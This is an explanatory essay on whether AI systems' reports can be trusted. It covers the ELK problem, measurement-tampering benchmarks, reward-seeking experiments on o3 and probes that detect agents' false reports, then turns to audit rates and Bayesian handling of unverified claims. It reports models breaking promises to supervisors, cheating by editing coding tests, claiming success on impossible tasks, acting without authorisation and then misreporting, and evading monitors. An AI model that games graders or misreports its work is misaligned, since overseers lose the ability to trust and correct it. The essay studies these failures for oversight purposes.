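| A robber took it and tampered clumsily | Yes | No | No |
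| A robber took it and tampered undetectably | No | No | Yes |

Nothing in the first three rows favours the direct translator. If the people who label the videos make any mistakes, training favours the simulator because it copies their mistakes. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares the outcome to a coin toss.

The Alignment Research Center, which had published the puzzle, offered prizes for solutions in early 2022. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, and gives a counterexample to each main family of proposals. One family rewarded reporters whose answers varied with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator always gives the same answers for the same video. But a reporter could also earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video.

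A more ingenious proposal involves an imagined robber who slides a screen in front of the camera, faster at each attempt. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames and never appears on the video. The human simulator's answer then jumps from "stolen" to "safe", although hardly anything in the vault has changed since the ninth attempt. A trainer could penalise such jumps. The proposal fails if the predictor describes the world in something like sentences, because adding the word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning while barely changing the sentence.

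These counterexamples are deliberately pessimistic. They prove that a method could fail with some possible model, but they do not show how often it would fail with the models developers actually train.

### Experiments with tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests the question on real language models. In one of its four tests, the vault is a list in a short computer program and the diamond is an item on the list. Lines of code written for a "protector" and a "robber" add items, remove them or interfere with the checks. The program then takes three measurements: how shiny the shiniest item is, how hard the hardest item is, and whether the printed contents mention a diamond. In one example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the other two checks, so all three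 measurements indicate a diamond.

The training data contained 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10 percent of the untrusted programs, all three measurements were positive but the diamond was gone. The methods under test had no labels identifying those programs. Roger and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen genuine case above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing would score 0.5.

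Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond test, though the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a model trained on the true answers. Another test is more relevant to the chemist's 400 checked claims. It used stories written by GPT-4 about an AI system that must reach a profit target and sometimes plans to deceive its auditors. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, was trained on the trusted stories and then scored well below 0.5 on the others. It had learned a pattern that fitted every trusted case but tended to give wrong answers on the rest. A model trained on the true answers was almost perfect on the same stories, so the information needed to answer correctly was available.

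The method that worked best on the stories used disagreement between measurements. When some measurements are positive and others negative, something has probably interfered with them, so the researchers trained a probe to recognise those cases and then applied it to cases where every measurement agreed. The chemist could do the same with runs on which her two detectors disagree. But this depends on failed or partial tampering resembling successful tampering. In the last test, which used faulty programs that passed all their test cases, no method scored close to a model trained on the true answers. The researchers also built the tampering into the data by hand, and a system that tampers for its own reasons may leave different signs.

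Later work used "quirky" models, which developers train to answer correctly if a prompt mentions Alice and to follow a faulty rule if it mentions Bob. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) reports that probes trained only on easy, trusted examples recovered much of the truth on hard questions that the models answered untruthfully. This is the most encouraging evidence that honesty can transfer from easy cases to hard ones. But these models had to give the correct answer whenever Alice appeared, so their training favored keeping it available internally.

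Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried the more modest approach of flagging answers whose internal activity looks unlike that of trusted ones. They suspected that earlier detectors succeeded partly by relying on the name Alice, so they used 16 names for each character and tested the detectors on unfamiliar ones. This made detection harder on most tasks. On the same kind of scale as the diamond test, the best detector averaged 0.94 on one model and 0.79 on the other, and many results on tasks other than arithmetic were close to guessing. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

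### Which policy training produces

If a model's grader, the process that scores its answers in training, rewards the truth, nobody can tell by watching the model whether it is trying to report the truth or please the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what the model believed about its grader. They used four saved versions from a single OpenAI o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

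They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. The honesty tests used only the earliest and latest versions. One copy of each learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. Stating these preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but models tend to recognise that as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to follow the users' wishes because it thought graders would reward that.

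Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, in a task it could complete only by using it. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

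A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern. The researchers also tried choices with no moral content, such as two equivalent ways of writing a loop, and averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or (as a control) European law. Their choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between authorities other than the grader. However, the evidence that they sided more with the grader was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

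An overseer who saw only the late version that believed its grader rewards honesty would have found that it kept its promise 91 percent of the time. It would have looked more honest than either early copy. But its honesty depended largely on that belief, and an overseer cannot detect such a dependence from a record of successful checks.

The result comes from one training run of one model family and short coding tasks. The invented documents may also have changed more than the intended belief. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate of broken promises well below its starting level, probably because they drew attention to honesty. When Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, it usually identified the right authority, but it often failed for the model trained to please users.

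The experiment also doesn't show what such a model would do if it believed that no grader would ever assess a claim. It might default to reporting what it observed, or it might keep giving whatever answer a typical grader would like. Højmark and colleagues use "reward-seeking" to mean acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, and they treat it as a matter of degree that varies with the kind of task. The chemist's system could therefore report what it observed when it measures purity, but say what a grader would like when it announces a discovery.

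Some training makes a model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader. On one coding-style choice, those beliefs shifted the behaviour of the open model gpt-oss-120b by an average of 33 percentage points. The shift was 86 points in a copy that had learned to cheat on coding tests by editing them. Similar training increased the shift in a second model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 to 15 points. Honesty may also fail to transfer without any hidden motive. In OverclaimBench, a model that rarely concealed test failures often claimed to have read files it had never opened.

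### Reading a model's internal state

If a pleasing policy first works out the truth, the model should contain some trace of that truth while it answers. Researchers look for this trace in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it produces each word. A typical probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that a statement is true. To find the weights, a researcher records the model's activations on statements known to be true or false, then fits the weights that best separate the two groups.

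Such a probe may not work outside the setting it was trained in. Johnston and colleagues trained one to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, and hoped it would also reveal when a quirky model was following the faulty rule. It did much worse than a similar probe in earlier work on models with hidden harmful behaviour.

Two studies from October 2026 tested probes on agents' false reports. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, gave three small open models impossible tasks, such as ones that required an unavailable file, and similar tasks that were possible. People read the final reports, and the researchers labelled a report unfaithful if it claimed success on an impossible task. Of 3,210 runs, 940 were unfaithful. The probe scored a random unfaithful run higher than a random faithful one 91 to 93 percent of the time. The best language-model judges, which could read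 some or all of the agent's record, did so 83 to 84 percent of the time. When a high probe score triggered a request for the agent to review its work, one model's rate of unfaithful reports fell from 73.6 to 16.4 percent.

Part of the probe's success may come from recognising the task. Its accuracy fell when Xu and colleagues removed the activations from the agent's first step, which reflect only the instructions because the agent had not yet tried anything. They also make no claim about intent, so their probe may detect a confused agent as readily as a lying one.

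In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) compared true and false reports only within the same model and type of task, to guard against task recognition. Their agents sometimes acted without authorisation, then asked for permission as if they had not yet acted, and finally reported that a refusal had prevented them from acting. A probe of the agent's internal activity just before it wrote its report ranked a false report above a true one 74.5 percent of the time. When the agents were under no pressure, a classifier that read only the text scored 76 percent and the probe 67. When the researchers told agents to keep permissions out of their written reasoning, the probe scored 81 percent, the text classifier 78, and a language model that read the reasoning 65. Internal activity may therefore be most useful when an agent has learned to be careful about what it writes.

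The difference between 92 and 74.5 percent is larger in practice than it looks. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports are false, each probe's scores for true and false reports follow bell curves of equal width, and the overseer accepts false alarms on 5 percent of the true reports, which is 45 reports. The probe at 92 percent will catch about 63 of the false reports, and the probe at 74.5 percent will catch about 24.

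A probe for dishonesty also misses sincere mistakes. Fayyazi and colleagues found that their probe for unauthorised actions did not trigger when an attacker's instruction carried the user's name, because the agent took the instruction as genuine. If the chemist's system has mistaken a lamp for a glow, its internal state will match its report. The researchers did not test agents trained to hide their intentions from the probe, and they cite other work in which models evaded such monitors.

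### Translating internal activity into text

A probe tests for one thing that a researcher chose in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a tool that describes activations in writing. One language model turns a list of activations into text, and another tries to rebuild the activations from the text alone. The researchers train the two together, so a description counts as good if the second model can rebuild the activations from it. Nobody has to label the activations beforehand.

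Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text can reveal thoughts that the model never writes down. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach reports that the translated text indicated Claude had recognized it was being evaluated on 26 percent of the problems in a standard programming test. Such evidence can help an overseer judge whether a system behaved well because it expected a check. But the translations can contain false statements and vary with the part of the network examined, so Dubach recommends confirming a repeated theme by other means before relying on it.

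Good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description. The text could in principle carry information in its phrasing that the second model learns to decode and a human reader misses. The Alignment Research Center had raised the same objection to prize proposals that rewarded a reporter for being useful to another AI system. Rewarding the examined model for harmless-looking translations would add another problem, since the model could learn to produce activations that translate that way.

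The need for such tools is growing because newer models put less of their thinking into words. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, has therefore shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that can help within about 18 months. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that it was increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and use monitors that read activations directly.

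### Tools tested only where the truth is known

The researchers who built these probes needed examples with known answers to fit them, and more to test them. Xu and colleagues made tasks impossible so that they would know a claim of success was false, and Fayyazi and colleagues had a model compare each report with a log. *MechELK* (2026), a method for extracting hidden knowledge, counts how often the extracted answer matches the known one on three sets of test cases. *AI Safety at the Frontier* notes that earlier methods of translating activations into text also needed correct labels. The newer translator trains without labels, but checking whether its descriptions are true still requires comparing them with facts established in some other way.

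When a claim has a known answer, the truth is usually the same as what a careful checker would conclude. Suppose the laboratory system has one internal pattern for "the sample glowed" and another for "the chemist will conclude that the sample glowed". Either pattern would separate true claims from false ones in any set the chemist could check, so a probe fitted to that set could have found either. The two patterns might differ only in a case like Tuesday's. The ambiguity between the direct translator and the human simulator therefore applies to the probe too.

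The chemist can reduce this ambiguity by testing the probe on claims that the system wrongly believes nobody can check. She could install a second detector without telling the system, have the system report on 60 runs, and compare the probe's results with the hidden detector's files. If the runs include enough false reports and the probe makes no mistakes, its true error rate on such runs is probably below 5 percent. The test is invalid if the system has noticed the detector. It also covers only claims of the same kind, and there is no hidden detector that could record what a customer had already decided or what a jailed suspect would have done.

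## Setting an audit rate and deciding how far to rely on a claim

Some claims can be checked, but only with a lot of work and only before the evidence is gone. After most runs in the chemist's laboratory, a little material stays in the holder until a machine washes the holder at midnight. Until then, a technician can check the AI system's report by measuring the material again, which takes half an hour. At 200 runs a day, checking every report would take 100 hours of work. Checking a random 5 percent takes five hours, and the system cannot predict which reports the technician will check.

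### Drawing the sample before the evidence goes

The system files its report first, so it cannot tailor the report to whether it will be checked. Software outside the system's control then selects the report for checking with a 5 percent probability. If the report is selected, the technician sets the holder aside before the wash. If an event leaves nothing behind to check, the software must make the selection before the event and keep it secret. For example, the software could switch on a second detector for a random 5 percent of runs and reveal which ones only after the system has reported.

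Suppose instead that an inspector arrives at the end of the month and samples from the reports that can still be checked. The system has made 1,000 reports, 60 of them false. Material survives from 90 percent of the runs with true reports but only 20 percent of the runs with false ones, perhaps because runs that go wrong tend to use up their material.

| Reports | True | False | Share that are false |
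|---|---|---|---|
| All reports that month | 940 | 60 | 6% |
| Material survives | 846 | 12 | 1.4% |
| Material is gone | 94 | 48 | 34% |

A sample of 100 reports drawn from those with surviving material has about a 22 percent chance of containing no false report. If the software had drawn 100 reports as they came in, the chance of finding no false report among them would be less than one in 500. An inspector who has to start late should still draw from the full list of 1,000. About 14 of the 100 reports will have no material left, and the inspector should count those as unchecked rather than replace them with reports that are easier to check.

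If the chemist audited only exciting reports, as she might prefer, a system could avoid audits by reporting that nothing happened. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. A model answers a question and rates how much each part of the question influenced its answer. An auditor tests a rating by changing the rated part three times and counting how often the answer changes. Three trials give only a rough estimate, so even a truthful rating usually loses some points. If the auditor mostly checks the parts the model rated as important, the model can avoid this loss by rating a part zero.

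A simulated agent that maximised its score under this rule gave truthful ratings only 63 percent of the time. The rest of the time, it rated influential parts at zero. When the auditor assigned 10 percent of the audits without regard to the ratings, about 98 percent of the agent's ratings were truthful. Five real language models nearly always chose the highest-scoring report when the researchers showed them the scores, but did so much less often when they saw only a description of the rule. Current models therefore might not exploit a bad audit rule unprompted, but training under one could teach them to.

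The chemist can still check discoveries more often, as long as every report has some chance of an audit. Suppose she audits half of 40 reported discoveries and 5 percent of 960 routine reports, and finds four errors among the 20 discoveries and one among the 48 routine reports. Each audited discovery represents two reports and each audited routine report represents 20, so she should estimate 4 × 2 + 1 × 20 = 28 errors in 1,000 reports, or 2.8 percent. Dividing the five errors by the 68 audits would give 7.4 percent, which is misleading because it gives discoveries too much weight.

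### What penalty deters a lie

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models how an investor can keep a firm honest about the outcome of a project when only the firm can see it unless someone pays for a check. If the contract cannot involve chance, the best one resembles an ordinary loan, in which the firm pays a fixed sum and nobody looks at its books unless it says it cannot pay. Checking such claims at random can do better, since the threat of a check keeps the firm honest at a lower cost. If the punishment can be unlimited, the probability of a check can be very close to zero, but it cannot be exactly zero. The model also assumes that a check is always possible and never wrong. Neither assumption holds for a sample that has dissolved, and if there is no chance of detecting a lie, no penalty can discourage it.

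*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI systems that propose actions. Let V be the gain from a lie that nobody detects, L the penalty for one that somebody does, and p the chance of detection. If lying and honesty take equal effort, lying does not pay when

p × (V + L) ≥ V.

If a lie is worth 10 and has a 5 percent chance of detection, V + L must exceed 200, so the penalty must exceed 190. The audit rate equals the chance of detection only if every audit of a lie exposes it. If the technician's second measurement exposes half of the lies it tests, p falls to 2.5 percent and the penalty must exceed 390.

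Penalties on this scale are unusual even in law. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) cites Chinese fines of five to ten times the turnover from an unlicensed export. The paper's formula counts giving back the gain as part of the penalty. By that formula, a fine of ten times the turnover deters only if the authorities catch more than 10 percent of offenders, and a fine of five times only if they catch more than 20 percent.

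An AI system has no money to lose, but it can be penalised in training with a negative reward, which makes it less likely to repeat the answer that earned it. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, say that a model has an incentive towards a behaviour only when the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model thinks about rewards. Once training has ended, a bad audit result no longer changes the model, although the chemist can still stop using the model or send the result to its developer for the next round of training.

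Rare, large penalties are also awkward to train with. If a batch of training examples contains six lies and the audit rate is 5 percent, there is a 74 percent chance that nobody audits any of them, and the batch then makes lying more likely. The penalties outweigh this only over many batches. Training software also often limits extreme rewards to keep training stable. If the largest penalty it allows is 10, the auditor has to detect half of all lies that earn a reward of 10 when undetected.

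Raising the penalty can fail for another reason if the auditor is also a model that learns from rewards. As lies become rarer, the auditor gains less from checking, so it checks less and lying becomes worthwhile again. In the equilibrium that Agarwal and colleagues derive, the share of honest answers depends only on the auditor's rewards. If the auditor gains 5 for catching a lie, loses 1 for each audit and loses nothing for a false accusation, the share of honest answers is (5 − 1)/5, or 80 percent. Doubling the liar's total loss from being caught, from 200 to 400, halves the audit rate from 5 to 2.5 percent but leaves the share of honest answers at 80 percent.

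One response is to change the rewards as training proceeds. In one experiment, a coding model could submit a program or decline, and a second model tried to write a test that the program would fail. A controller switched between eight sets of rewards. The share of attempts in which the coding model submitted a wrong program fell from 61.9 to 28.6 percent, but stayed near 60 percent under fixed rewards. The drop came partly from the model declining more often, and the result is from a single training run.

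A simpler precaution is to commit to an audit rate in advance and keep to it even when the audits stop finding anything. Das and colleagues model an overseer who does this, and they prove that, under their assumptions, adjusting the rates after seeing the reports gives no advantage.

### What 300 clean audits establish

Audits also measure how often the system is wrong. If the true error rate were 1 percent, the chance that 300 random audits found no error would be 0.99^300, or 4.9 percent. After 300 clean audits, the chemist can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a shortcut for this calculation to surgeons. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, and n is more than 30, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate is 3/n.

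At ten audits a day, 300 audits take a month. If one of them finds an error, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6 percent. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent would take 3,000 audits without an error, or ten months, and a new version of the AI system would restart the count.

The limit applies only to the mix of reports from which the software drew the sample, and the overall error rate can be low even when the rate in one category is high. If one report in 100 announces a discovery, a system whose discoveries were all false could still have an overall error rate of 1 percent. A random sample of 300 reports would include about three discoveries. If all three are sound, the chemist can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than 63 percent of discoveries are false. To get a limit of 1 percent for discoveries, she needs to audit 300 of them and find none false. Neither kind of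 audit gives her much evidence about claims that nobody could have audited, unless the system is as honest in those claims as in the ones that could be audited.

### When the reported event is rare

Even a system that is almost always right can be wrong about most of the rare events it reports. Suppose that one sample in 1,000 glows, and that the system reports a glow for 95 percent of glowing samples and 1 percent of dark ones. Among 100,000 samples, 100 glow and the system reports 95 of them. It also reports a glow for 999 of the 99,900 dark samples. The system is correct for about 99 percent of all samples, but only 95 of its 1,094 reported glows are real. A report therefore raises the probability of a glow from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent.

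The chemist's estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. Suppose she gets 1 percent from 300 audits of dark runs, none of which revealed a false alarm. Then 1 percent is an upper limit, not her best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits to be conservative may backfire in later decisions, and recommends using all the available information. If she had considered every false-alarm rate equally plausible before the audits, her estimate of the rate afterwards would be 1 in 302, or 0.33 percent. A report would then raise the probability of a glow to 22 percent. If she used the upper limit instead, she might dismiss a report that deserves a follow-up.

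The philosopher David Hume made a similar comparison in his 1748 essay on miracles, where he held that testimony can establish a miracle only if the testimony's being false would be even more miraculous than the event. In the chemist's laboratory, the system correctly reports a glow in about 0.1 percent of runs and falsely reports one in about 1 percent. A false report would be less surprising than a correct one, so by Hume's standard she should not believe the system when it reports a glow.

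Millican (2013), who defends Hume, summarises the objections of John Earman, a philosopher who applies Bayes' rule to evidence. Earman calls Hume's maxim trivial because it only requires testimony to make the event more likely than not. He also denies that testimony loses force as the event becomes more unusual. His second point is arithmetically correct if the system's error rates stay the same. A report multiplies the odds of a glow by 0.95/0.01, or 95, whether glows are common or rare. If half of all samples glowed, the same report would raise the probability to 99 percent. Even if the maxim is trivial, someone told that a system is 99 percent accurate can easily forget to apply it.

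Earman's other objection is that several witnesses could establish even a miracle. If two independent systems with the same error rates both reported the glow, each report would multiply the odds by 95, and together they would raise the probability to 90 percent. A third report would raise it to 99.9 percent. Ahmed replies in *Hume and the Independent Witnesses* that witnesses can lack the necessary independence even if they have not colluded.

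Ahmed's reply applies especially to copies of one AI model. Suppose half of the false alarms come from a cause that affects every copy, such as a flash from a lamp. All the copies will then report a glow in at least 0.5 percent of dark runs, so their agreement can multiply the odds by no more than 200. The probability cannot rise above 17 percent, however many copies the chemist uses. If the copies share all their errors, it stays at 9 percent.

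When a model answers the same question repeatedly, its wrong answers can often match. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers from GPT-4.1, an older model, with each set answering one difficult science question. In sets where at least 80 percent of the answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3 with and without written reasoning. Reasoning made the models more accurate, but it also made their remaining errors more alike. On similar questions with three wrong options each, two wrong answers matched 61 to 65 percent of the time without reasoning and 74 to 77 percent with it, compared with a third if the models had picked wrong options at random.

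Using different models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.9 would be worth 1.1 judges. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors.

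### Acting on a claim that nobody has verified

Whether a probability of 9 percent is enough to act on depends on the cost of each mistake. If acting on a false claim would lose F and ignoring a true one would lose M, acting has the lower expected loss when the probability that the claim is true exceeds

F / (F + M).

Suppose the chemist could spend the month's budget of 30,000 euros on the compound, and a real compound would be worth 300,000 euros after costs. She should spend the budget if the chance that the compound is real is more than 30/330, or 9.1 percent. She gives a 9 percent chance that the sample glowed, and a 30 percent chance that the compound was responsible if it did. The chance that the compound is real is therefore less than 3 percent, so she should not spend the budget on Friday.

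Before deciding whether to abandon the compound, she can make a fresh sample with purer solvent, which would cost 500 euros and take a week. In her list of forecasts, the chance of a glow is 0.6 if the compound is real and 0.2 if an impurity caused Tuesday's glow, and she adds 0.01 for the case in which Tuesday's report was false. She should spend the budget if she sees a glow, which would make the compound 42 percent likely, and drop it otherwise, because the chance would then be only 1 percent. She has less than a 4 percent chance of seeing a glow, but the possible gain is so large that the test is worth about 4,000 euros on average. A delay is worthwhile only if it could bring evidence that would change her decision. If she goes ahead, she should start with steps she can undo, such as renting an instrument by the week before buying one.

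When a decision is urgent and irreversible, less of this is possible, but often some still is. Suppose an AI system with the same error rates watches a chemical reactor. At 18:00, it reports that the pressure jumped for one second, a sign that a runaway reaction has begun. The pressure gauge keeps no record. The engineer on duty can flood the reactor, which stops any reaction but destroys a batch worth 200,000 euros. If a runaway reaction has begun and she does nothing, the reactor will explode and cause 5 million euros of damage. Runaway reactions begin in one batch in 1,000, so with these error rates there is a 91 percent chance that the report is false.

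She first evacuates the site, which loses an hour's work and is easy to reverse. With nobody in danger, she can compare the remaining options by cost. One is to turn the cooling to full, which costs 5,000 euros, and spend ten minutes watching a thermometer that shares no wiring with the pressure gauge. Suppose a runaway reaction has a 3 percent chance of causing an explosion in that time. The thermometer would show a rise in 98 percent of runaway reactions and 2 percent of normal batches.

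| Option | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Ignore the report | 434,000 euros |
| Flood the reactor at once | 200,000 euros |
| Cool and wait ten minutes, then flood only if the temperature rises | 47,000 euros |

She waits to see whether the temperature rises. If it does, the probability of a runaway reaction is 82 percent and she floods the reactor. If it does not, the probability is about 0.2 percent. Keeping the batch then has an expected loss of just under 10,000 euros, far less than the batch is worth, so she keeps it. Waiting is best unless the chance of an explosion during the ten-minute wait is above about 40 percent. Without a thermometer, she should flood the reactor at once, even though the report is probably false.

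Whatever she does, she should record the report as unverified, along with how likely she thought it was to be true and why she acted as she did. This matters most if she floods the reactor without a second reading. Flooding ends the reaction whether or not it was running away, so nobody will find out if the report was true. Someone who later counted every flooded reactor as a runaway reaction would conclude that the system had never raised a false alarm.
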